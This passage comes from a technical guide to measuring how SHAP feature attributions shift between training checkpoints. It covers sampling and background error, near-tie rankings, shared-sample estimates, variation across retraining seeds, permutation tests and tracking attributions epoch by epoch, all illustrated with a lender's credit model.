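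Much of the library's advantage over basic KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled subset of features along with its complement, the set of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests of Leverage SHAP, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains the benefit by proving that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression that also fits interactions between pairs of features. Pairing doesn't help for every model, and *Adalina* (2026) derives the condition under which it does.

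*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for $d$ features, a number of subsets proportional to $d\log^4 d$ is enough for KernelSHAP to keep the higher-order part of its error small, and $d\log^2 d$ is enough for Leverage SHAP. The constants are unknown, so an analyst still has to measure the error on the actual checkpoints.

Drawing more subsets does not reduce the error from the background sample. Each $v(S)$ is an average over background rows, so a different draw of rows changes it. Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of 100 background rows five times. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, two runs on the same applicant disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. The dataset has ten features, and the budget of 1,024 subsets covers every possible subset, so the disagreement probably came from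 the background rows.

Compressing the background into cluster averages with k-means made the runs agree much more closely, but it also changed the values they were estimating. In 78% to 90% of these explanations, the top three features differed from those in the full-background explanation by more than the random baseline. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not enough to show that the attributions are accurate for the intended background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* recommends using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set, after a pilot with about 100 rows to estimate the computation required.

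For tree models, exact methods such as interventional TreeSHAP remove the error that comes from sampling feature subsets. For other models with few features, KernelSHAP can evaluate every subset. But exact values do not measure how much attributions vary between training runs.

### Errors in global importance

Averaging over a limited number of inputs adds another source of error to global importance. *φ-Table* (2025) compared global rankings from 50, 100 and 300 inputs with a reference ranking from up to 600, and found that the rankings were stable even at the small sizes. This result applies to the paper's own datasets, and a probe set of rare cases may need more inputs. For a formal margin of error, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for the population average of absolute SHAP values.

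Taking absolute values also turns noise into apparent importance. If a feature's true attribution is zero on every input, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, its global importance will be about 0.016. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because the positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If one checkpoint's estimates are noisier than the other's, its unimportant features will appear to matter more. Averaging several SHAP runs for each input before taking absolute values reduces this bias.

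### Near-ties

Suppose two features have true importances of 0.20 and 0.19, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. The estimated gap between them has a mean of 0.01 and a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2}=0.028$. The probability that the estimates put the features in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.028}\right)\approx0.36$$

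where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two runs on the same checkpoint disagree if exactly one of them has the wrong order, which happens with probability 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%. That is almost as often as two coin tosses disagree. The problem shrinks quickly as the gap grows:

| True gap | Wrong order in one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
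| 0.01 | 36% | 46% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 7% |

If savings and loan size swap ranks between checkpoints with a gap this small, the swap is therefore no evidence that training changed anything.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether a ranking is reliable. One test starts with the top feature and checks whether it beats every feature below it, then moves down the ranking until a comparison fails. Another checks whether the top k features are the right set, regardless of their order. They also give a formula for the number of samples needed to separate features $i$ and $j$:

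$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the corresponding normal quantile (1.96 for 5%), and $\tilde\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution to feature $i$'s estimate. If the estimated gap between the two features above is 0.01, separating them would take about 31 times as many samples as it took to get the standard error of 0.02.

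Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks for five datasets, using 30 inputs from each and explaining each input 50 times. The error rates never exceeded the chosen level. But on the German Credit dataset at the 5% level, the test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. They also warn against adding samples until an ordinary test becomes significant, which produces too many false positives, and provide a sequential test that allows repeated checking.

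When a full ranking isn't reliable, a coarser one may be. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which studies uncertainty in the outputs of a tree's leaves, suggests putting features in the same tier when it can't tell which ranks higher. In the lending example, savings and loan size could share a tier below debt. The paper also points out that two features should be compared by taking the difference between their attributions under the same conditions, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one attribution is consistently larger. The same reasoning applies to sampling error, so an analyst can calculate the difference within each SHAP run and see how often its sign changes across runs.

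### The attribution-separability study

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They run an explanation method many times on the same model and input, and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's attribution. The distance between two features' distributions is

$$D(p_i,p_j)=1-\frac{\int\min(p_i,p_j)}{\int\max(p_i,p_j)}$$

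The separation between two distributions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, with $z=\Delta/2\sigma$. The near-tie between 0.20 and 0.19 has a distance of 0.33, far below the threshold of 0.9. To reach the threshold, the gap has to be about 2.7 standard errors, or 0.053 in that example. Two features this far apart would appear in the wrong order in about 3% of runs.

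The experiments covered four tabular datasets, with 50 test inputs from each and 50 runs per input. Conti and colleagues compared SHAP with two other explanation methods, LIME and DiCE, and with random scores. LIME fits a simple model around each input, and DiCE generates changed inputs that would alter the prediction. For a random forest, the percentages of inputs on which SHAP and LIME were at least as stable as each other were:

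| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

Conti and colleagues found that SHAP's values on Churn and Diabetes were practically identical from run to run, so neighbouring features in the ranking were fully separated. They used a common background dataset and attribute the near-identical values to the large number of samples. Hwang and colleagues found large disagreements, but they drew new background rows for each run.

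The number of runs made little difference in most cases, although using only five overstated the separation on Mobile. Conti and colleagues also identify two weaknesses of their measure. An explanation method that always returns the same wrong values gets a perfect score, and two features with equal average attributions can look well separated if one is much noisier than the other.

None of these experiments compared checkpoints. An analyst could apply the same distance to one feature's distributions at two checkpoints, but the distance would reach 1 for even a tiny shift once the estimates were precise enough. It can help show that a shift is larger than the noise, but not that the shift is large enough to matter.

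### Using the same random samples at both checkpoints

When two checkpoints are similar, much of the estimation error is the same at both and can cancel out of the shift. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a background of zeros, and suppose training turns it into $1.2x_1x_2$. The true attributions rise from 0.5 to 0.6 for both features. Now estimate them from a single random ordering at each checkpoint:

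| Orderings | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first at both | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.2 | 0 and +0.2 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ first | 0 and 1 | 1.2 and 0 | +1.2 and −1.0 |

The true shift is +0.1 for each feature. Each estimated shift is off by 0.1 with the same ordering and by 1.1 with different orderings, even though the individual attributions are equally inaccurate in both cases.

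The errors cancel because the estimators are linear in the model's outputs. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) gives a sampled estimator in which this is easy to see:

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{d}+\frac{M}{m}\sum_{S\in\mathcal B}c_j(S)\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The set $\mathcal B$ contains $m$ subsets drawn from the $M=2^d-2$ possible ones. The weight $c_j(S)$ depends only on the size of $S$ and on whether it contains $j$, not on the model. KernelSHAP's least-squares solution is also a weighted sum of the values $v(S)$, with weights that the sampled subsets determine. If both checkpoints share the subsets and background rows, the linearity of exact SHAP values therefore carries over to the estimates:

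$$\hat\phi_j(f_B)-\hat\phi_j(f_A)=\hat\phi_j(f_B-f_A)$$

When the SHAP values for both checkpoints are estimated from the same samples, the error in the shift equals the error in estimating SHAP values for $f_B-f_A$. Suppose the later checkpoint's output, $f_B$, is 1.1 times the earlier one's, $f_A$, and the earlier attributions have a standard error of 0.02. With separate samples, the later attributions have a standard error of 0.022, so the shift has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.022^2}=0.030$. With shared samples, the shift has a standard error of 0.002, because $f_B-f_A$ is a tenth of $f_A$. Matching that precision with separate samples would take over 200 times as many samples.

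Sharing samples reduces the standard error of the shift less as the checkpoints diverge, and can even increase it. If training reversed every effect, so that $f_B=-f_A$, the standard error would be 0.04 with shared samples and 0.028 with separate ones. Such a reversal is unlikely between neighbouring epochs, but sharing may help little between distant training stages.

Feature selection breaks the linearity. The SHAP library's default settings for KernelSHAP can include a step that keeps only some features in the regression and gives the others an attribution of exactly zero. Since the selection depends on the model's outputs, this step may keep different features at the two checkpoints even when both use the same subsets. A feature could then appear to go from unused to used because it narrowly passed the selection at the later checkpoint. Patel switched this step off, noting that 1,500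 sampled subsets were plenty for a regression with 12 features.

Fixing the random seed may not guarantee shared samples. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting they used did not control which subsets KernelSHAP chose when it sampled only some of them. A quick check is to explain one checkpoint twice with the same seed, which should give identical values. It is more reliable to use a single KernelSHAP run to explain either $f_B-f_A$ or a function that returns both checkpoints' outputs.

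### Reporting a shift with its error

A comparison can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the settings, switch off feature selection, and choose several random seeds. Patel used three repeats and Hwang and colleagues used five, but ten gives a steadier estimate of the error.
2. For each seed, explain both checkpoints with the same subsets and background rows, and subtract to get one estimate of the shift for every feature and input.
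3. Average these estimates over the seeds. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds is the standard error of the average shift.
4. Compare the runs from different seeds within each checkpoint, which gives the re-explanation variation. Calculate any rank correlation or top-k overlap for these pairs too.
5. Repeat the comparison with a few new draws of the shared background rows, unless the background is a fixed reference or the whole dataset.
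6. For averages over the probe set, calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole inputs. Repeated explanations of one applicant are not independent evidence about applicants in general.

The standard error of the shared-sample shift, from step 3, is the right measure for judging whether a shift is real. The re-explanation variation from step 4 shows whether someone who ran SHAP once at each checkpoint, with separate samples, would notice it. Patel compared explanations that shared a seed but measured the noise between different seeds, so he pointed out that a change smaller than this noise may still be real.

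When Patel explained his unchanged model twice, the attribution for age typically moved by 0.00036. Binning the ages moved it by 0.0009 to 0.0215, or 2.4 to 59 times as much, depending on the binning scheme. He also applied Holm's correction for multiple tests. A checkpoint comparison needs a similar correction, because with 100 features and a 5% significance level, about five would otherwise appear to shift even if none had.

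Suppose each attribution for the applicant at the start of this section has a standard error of 0.02 in a single run. Two runs on the same checkpoint would then typically differ by about 0.019. Debt's shift of −0.55 is 29 times as large, so any reasonable procedure would detect it. Savings shifted by only −0.01, about half the typical difference between runs. If ten runs with shared samples gave that shift a standard error of 0.002, it would be a real change in the model's output for this applicant, but too small to justify a claim that the model now relies less on savings.

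## Variation between training runs

As noted earlier, a shift that exceeds the estimation error shows that a model changed, but not that a new training objective changed it. The second claim also has to allow for retraining variation, which is the difference in attributions between models that come from the same recipe but different random seeds. Each claim has its own reference comparison:

| Claim | The shift must stand out from | What the analyst repeats |
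|---|---|---|
| The model changed between these checkpoints | Re-explanation variation | The SHAP estimates for each checkpoint |
| The new objective caused the change | Re-explanation variation and retraining variation | The training, with several seeds for each objective |

Retraining a model can change its SHAP feature ranking much more than redrawing the background data used to explain it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured both effects on a public dataset with 30 measurements of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if its order in the global ranking reversed more than 10% of the time. When they explained one neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, drawing new background rows each time, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.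 Their general set-up also gave each seed a different split of the data, so the 87% may include more than the effect of the seed.

### Why equally accurate models differ

If two features are identical in the data, such as a salary that appears in two columns, the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ make the same prediction for every real applicant. Interventional SHAP nevertheless gives all the credit to a different feature in each model, as it did for the salary and savings checkpoints earlier. Any weights on the two features that add up to 1 also produce the same predictions. For example, if an applicant has a value of 1 for both features and the background mean is 0, the attributions for $3x_1-2x_2$ are 3 and −2.

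In a linear model without a penalty on the weights, the random starting point decides which of these solutions training reaches. If the loss on an example is $\ell(w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\,y)$, its gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $\ell'\cdot x_j$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the model's output. Since $x_1=x_2$, both weights have the same gradient and move by the same amount at every step, so $w_1-w_2$ never changes. Suppose the best sum of the weights is 1. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The more important feature is $x_1$ in the first run and $x_2$ in the second, and no amount of further training will make them agree. (L1 and L2 penalties change this, each in its own way.)

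Gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the errors so far, favour one of two correlated features for a different reason. Once an early tree has split on one, the other has less left to explain. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the favoured feature had only about twice as many splits as the other with single-split trees, and 1.3 times as many with trees three levels deep, so the formula is a rough guide at best. Random forests grow their trees independently, so a large forest should divide the importance almost evenly.

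### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turn this problem into a theorem about global rankings. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model $f$ if feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$, where $\phi_j(f)$ is the global importance of $j$.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

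The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the class contains one model that gives $j$ higher importance and another that gives $k$ higher importance. In that case, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model at once.

The proof is short. Suppose $f$ favours $j$ and $f'$ favours $k$, where $j$ and $k$ are two such features. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking then also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$, but a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts $k$ above $j$. Caraker and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

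The result follows almost directly from the assumption, because one fixed ranking can't match two models that disagree. The proof never uses the correlation itself. The paper uses a symmetry argument to show when models disagree. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the model class includes the swapped version of every model in it. The swapped model then has the same expected loss but ranks the two features in the opposite order. If the training algorithm also treats the two features alike, and exact ties never happen, each order has a probability of ½, so two independent runs will disagree about the pair half the time.

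Correlation between features is a warning sign, but their ranking becomes unreliable only when they also have similar importance. In the breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order reversed in only 2%. On loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none had an unstable order.

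The theorem also does not rule out agreement on the size of attributions. In the earlier salary and savings example, the conditional rule reversed the order of the two features but changed each attribution by only 0.1.

Grouping correlated features, as described earlier, often removes the disagreement, but the analyst has to add the signed values before taking absolute values. For the model $3x_1-2x_2$, this gives the pair a total of 1, the same as for the models $x_1$ and $x_2$. Adding the absolute values instead would give 5.

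### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's global importance:

$$\bar\phi_j=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\phi_j(f_i)$$

If the runs are independent, the variance of this average is $1/M$ times the variance for a single model. Two symmetric features end up close to a tie, which is a fair description of what the recipe produces. For features that do differ, let $\Delta$ be the gap between their average importances and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap from run to run. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the analyst needs about

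$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the perimeter and area features, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. In the experiment, the order reversed 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages of 25 models, and never with averages of 50. The last figure is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models in total and therefore only one set of 50 different models to average. The approximation behind the formula gives a reversal rate of about 14% for averages of 50.

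A more basic objection to averaging is that the result may not describe any model. If half the runs produce $f=x_1$ and half produce $f=x_2$, the average importance is ½ for each feature, but every model relies entirely on one of them. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, calls this a "ghost explanation". The objection is decisive if the lender wants to explain a decision by the model it uses. It matters less for comparing two training objectives, where the question is what each tends to produce. Even so, the analyst should report the spread along with the average.

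### Models or evaluation data

Studies of retraining often change several things at once. For example, a new train–test split changes both the rows the model learns from and the rows SHAP explains, but only differences in the model count as retraining variation.

In their main experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast tumour data, each with its own seed and its own split, and used TreeSHAP to explain each model on its own test rows. In this set-up, 37% of feature pairs were unstable. When they kept the training and test rows fixed and changed only the seed, the figure fell to 23%, all of which comes from the models. They attribute the remaining 14 percentage points to the changing test sets, but the training rows had changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

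A further experiment suggests that the training rows do matter. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed, trained each of 50 models on a different 80% of the rows, and found 45 unstable pairs. When they kept the data fixed and varied only XGBoost's internal sampling of rows, they found 67 unstable pairs.

They also found that without this internal sampling, the seed has no effect and all 50 models give identical rankings. An analyst who varied only the seed in that case would measure no variation between retrained models and conclude that any shift was due to the objective. Analysts can avoid this error by first checking that the seed changes the model.

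Cross-validation mixes the same two sources of variation. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained classifiers to detect attacks in network traffic. They divided each dataset into five folds, trained a model on every combination of four, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value on the held-out fold. The average Spearman correlation between two folds' rankings was 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84 on the three datasets they reported.

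Those correlations are hard to use as a reference for retraining variation. Each model was explained on different data, which should lower the correlations, but any two models shared three quarters of their training rows, which should raise them. The rankings also covered 48 to 90 features, and rankings that long can correlate strongly just because the same features are always near the bottom. Among the 7 to 12 entropy features the study focused on, the correlation was only 0.57 to 0.66. Explaining all five models on one probe set that none of them had trained on would at least remove the differences in evaluation data.

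Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, look at the whole distribution of a feature's importance instead of comparing rankings. They draw a bootstrap sample of the data (a sample of the same size, with replacement), train a model on it, and compute SHAP values on the rows that the sample happened to miss. For each feature they add up the absolute values, and they repeat the procedure up to 1,000 times. They then score feature $j$ by

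$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the proportion of runs in which its importance is zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero importances and $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all runs.

In a simulation with 1,000 features, 10 of which affected the outcome, a single SHAP run gave the strongest of the ten an importance of 0.00, while the bootstrap score ranked it first. This discrepancy seems to come from differences between the trained models, because an importance that low means the trees hardly used the feature on any row. In general, though, the bootstrap method changes both the training rows and the rows being explained. Xiang and colleagues kept the model's random seed fixed and left the effect of varying it to future work.

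The RoSHAP score is also awkward for comparing training objectives. A feature whose importance is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, scores 20. If a new objective makes the runs more consistent and halves the standard deviation, the score doubles to 40, although the median is still 10. Reporting the median, the standard deviation and how often the importance is zero separately avoids this confusion.

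### Do retrained models form distinct groups?

If a training recipe led to two or three distinct kinds of model, a shift between objectives might only mean that the two runs had produced different kinds. Bensmail tested for this by training 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of the breast tumour data. Within a split, every model had the same training and test rows, so any differences in SHAP values come from the models.

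The regularisation strength, which controls how heavily training penalises large coefficients, varied from run to run. A clustering algorithm found two groups of global importances in every split, and the models in both groups had similar accuracy. When Bensmail fixed the strength, only one group remained. But the fitting algorithm was deterministic, so all 1,000 of those runs produced the same model. The result is evidence that attributions depend on the regularisation strength, but it doesn't show how seeds affect them.

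It is also doubtful that the two groups are really distinct. Before clustering, Bensmail's method subtracts the average importance vector and scales each result to length one. Take four runs that give two features evenly spaced importances:

| Importances | After subtracting the average | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.3 and +0.3 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.1 and +0.1 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
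| 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.1 and −0.1 | +0.71 and −0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | +0.3 and −0.3 | +0.71 and −0.71 |

The scaling turns a gradual change into two perfectly separated groups. The effect will be weaker for real importances, which have more dimensions and don't lie on a straight line, but Bensmail's plots show the runs along a smooth arc.

Bensmail argues that the groups can't just reflect regularisation, because each contains runs from nearly the whole range of strengths, and runs with similar strengths can fall into different groups. This is hard to reconcile with a deterministic algorithm, which should produce nearly equal models from nearly equal strengths. Perhaps another setting also varied, or the recorded strengths did not match the runs.

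The same study trained random forests, which do depend on the seed, and plots of their importances showed two regions. But the described protocol also varied the number and depth of the trees, so the effect of the seed is unclear.

In Bensmail's study, a model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of malignancy and a model from the other gave it 4%, although both were about 95% accurate overall. Models with the same accuracy can therefore make different predictions, unlike $x_1$ and $x_2$ above, and this accounts for some of the difference in their attributions.

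### A permutation test over seeds

To find out whether an objective changes the attributions, the lender can train several models with each objective, using a different seed for every run and keeping the data and the number of steps the same. It explains all of them with the same probe set and SHAP settings, and then calculates the similarity of every pair of runs. Here are invented cosine similarities for three runs with the old objective (A1 to A3) and three with the new one (B1 to B3):

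| | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| A2 | | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| A3 | | | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| B1 | | | | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| B2 | | | | | 0.88 |

The average similarity is 0.88 for runs with the same objective and 0.70 for runs with different objectives. The test statistic is the difference, 0.18.

If the objective made no difference, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and any other assignment of them would be just as likely to give a difference this large. A permutation test therefore recalculates the statistic for every possible assignment. Swapping the labels of A3 and B1, for example, reduces it to −0.01. The p-value is the proportion of assignments that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

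There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs get the label A. In this example, the real assignment gives the largest possible statistic, because the six similarities within objectives are the six highest in the table. But exchanging the names of the two objectives gives the same value, so two of the 20 assignments tie for first place. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Even perfect separation can't reach the usual 5% level with three seeds per objective:

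| Seeds per objective | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Explaining more inputs doesn't lower these limits, since the number of training runs stays the same. Shuffling the 15 similarities individually would give far more permutations, but it would be a mistake because each run appears in five of them, so they are not independent.

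It also helps to report the average similarity for each objective separately. A new objective might leave the typical attributions unchanged but make them vary more from run to run, and a single statistic may not show this.

An analyst can use the same permutations to test individual features, with the difference in average importance as the statistic, but multiple testing limits how many. With five seeds per objective, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which passes Holm's correction at the 5% level only if the analyst tests six features or fewer. Running one overall test and then testing a few features chosen in advance is more realistic.

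### Pairing runs from a shared checkpoint

When the new objective belongs to a later training stage, the lender doesn't need to repeat the earlier stage for every run. It can start all the runs from one saved checkpoint and compare them in pairs:

1. For each seed, make two copies of the shared checkpoint.
2. Train one copy with the old objective and the other with the new one, for the same number of steps and with the same examples in the same order.
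3. Explain both final models with the same settings, and subtract the old objective's attributions from the new objective's.

Let $f_0$ be the shared checkpoint, and let $f_{A,s}$ and $f_{B,s}$ be the models that seed $s$ produces under the old and new objectives. The difference between their shifts is

$$\bigl[\phi_j(f_{B,s})-\phi_j(f_0)\bigr]-\bigl[\phi_j(f_{A,s})-\phi_j(f_0)\bigr]=\phi_j(f_{B,s})-\phi_j(f_{A,s})$$

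The starting checkpoint cancels out, and so does any change that extra training would have caused under either objective. Suppose six pairs give these global importances for credit score:

| Seed | Old objective | New objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | +0.09 |
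| 6 | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |

The average difference is 0.07. If the lender ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.04, and the result would be inconclusive. The differences within pairs are much more consistent, with a standard error of 0.008.

Because the data are paired, the permutation test swaps the two labels only within a pair. Six pairs allow $2^6=64$ assignments. All six differences are positive, so only the real assignment and its mirror image give an average this far from zero, and the p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. Five pairs would not be enough, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/32 = 0.0625. Bouke and colleagues met the same limit when they compared models over five folds.

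Pairing runs by seed reduces the noise only if a seed has a similar effect under both objectives. That is plausible when the two objectives use the same examples in the same order. It is less likely in preference training that generates new answers as it goes, because the two models soon train on different text. If the paired differences vary as much as unpaired ones would, pairing has not reduced the noise, and it leaves fewer possible permutations for the test.

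Starting every run from a shared checkpoint also limits the conclusion to runs from that checkpoint. In the example of the duplicated salary column, $w_1-w_2$ keeps its value from the shared checkpoint, so every later run divides the credit in a similar way. Runs from a different checkpoint might divide it quite differently.

Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on movie-review sentiment with five seeds. They measured each word's importance by the attention it received, not with SHAP. After both one and three epochs, the word rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between runs, and 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. All five runs started from the same pretrained model, so these figures don't include variation from pretraining.

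To draw a general conclusion about the objective, an analyst has to repeat the comparison from several independently trained starting checkpoints. The analyst should first average the results within each starting checkpoint, since even twenty pairs from one checkpoint provide evidence about only that checkpoint. Few organisations can afford several pretraining runs of a large language model. When full retraining is impractical, Bensmail suggests sampling checkpoints or repeating only the fine-tuning. Repeated fine-tuning measures the variation in that stage, but checkpoints from one run share most of their training history, so the differences between them are a poor substitute for the variation between retrained models.

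## Following attributions epoch by epoch

Comparing two checkpoints shows how much the attributions shifted, but not when. To find out, an analyst can compute attributions for a series of checkpoints from one run, using the same probe set and settings for each, and plot the shift against the training step.

### Consecutive and long-range comparisons

Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it shows how fast the attributions are changing. Comparing each with the final checkpoint shows how far they still have to go. The two curves can look very different. Here is income's share of the total absolute attribution in two invented runs of the lender's model:

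| Epoch | Run A: share | Run A: distance from final | Run B: share | Run B: distance from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Income loses almost half its share in run A and ends where it started in run B. But the consecutive shift is 0.05 at every epoch in both runs, so plotting it would give the same flat line for each.

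Noise makes slow change even harder to see. Suppose each share has a standard error of 0.02 and the analyst draws separate samples for each checkpoint. The difference between any two checkpoints then has a standard error of 0.028, however far apart they are. One step of 0.05 is only 1.8 standard errors, while the whole decline of 0.30 is 11. Saving checkpoints twice as often would halve each step without reducing the noise. Using the same samples for every checkpoint, as described earlier, does reduce it.

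Adding up the absolute consecutive shifts doesn't help, because the noise adds up too. Over 20 steps, an attribution that never changed would appear to move a total of about 0.45. Rank correlations can miss slow change. If credit score accounts for the rest of the attribution in run A, the order of the two features stays the same until they tie at epoch 5.

Comparing each checkpoint with the final one reveals the decline in run A, but the distance always falls to zero at the end, so the curve seems to converge even if the attributions are still changing when training stops. Comparing every pair of checkpoints is safer. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs but need only 20 sets of SHAP values. The late checkpoints all resemble one another if the attributions have settled, whereas steady drift means that similarity decreases as the checkpoints get further apart.

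Real networks may fall between these extremes. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the empirical neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example affects the outputs on others. After an early transition, the kernel kept changing, but only within a narrow cone of directions. Although this finding concerns the kernel rather than attributions, it is a reason to compare checkpoints that are further apart as well as neighbouring ones.

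### Spacing the checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss the most eventful part of training. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think on prompts it got wrong after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. They used a form of relevance propagation to explain the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a correct alternative. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Fine-tuning continued to step 43,000, and checkpoints every 10,000 steps would have put both changes in the first interval.

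Part of the first change may be a selection effect. Tan and colleagues chose the prompts because the model failed on them at step 1,000, so its preference for the wrong token was probably unusually strong at that checkpoint. That preference would tend to weaken at the next checkpoint even if the model had not improved in general. Selection is a less likely explanation for the later change.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, studied four models that predict whether an immune cell's receptor binds to a given protein fragment. They chose how often to record feature importance based on the length of each run. They recorded it every epoch in a run of 50 epochs, every 4 epochs in runs of 200 and every 6 in runs of 300, or about 50 times per run.

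Some of their curves never settled. For one model, the match between the residues it treated as important and those closest together in the real molecules fluctuated throughout training. The patterns were similar across three seeds in the two models they checked, but changed when they explained the same model with another method. Because the patterns depended on the method and they didn't use SHAP, a curve from Grad-CAM or relevance propagation is a poor guide to the SHAP curve for the same run.

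### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) proposed reducing such a curve to a single epoch, when a model's explanations become stable. He fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Each run lasted five epochs, and he repeated every setting with three seeds.

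After each epoch, Dhayalkar explained the same 500 validation examples with gradient×input, always for the correct label. He took the absolute attribution of each token and divided it by the total for the example. If $\tilde E_t(x)$ is the resulting list of shares at epoch $t$, the drift is

$$D_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Bigl[1-\rho\bigl(\tilde E_t(x),\tilde E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

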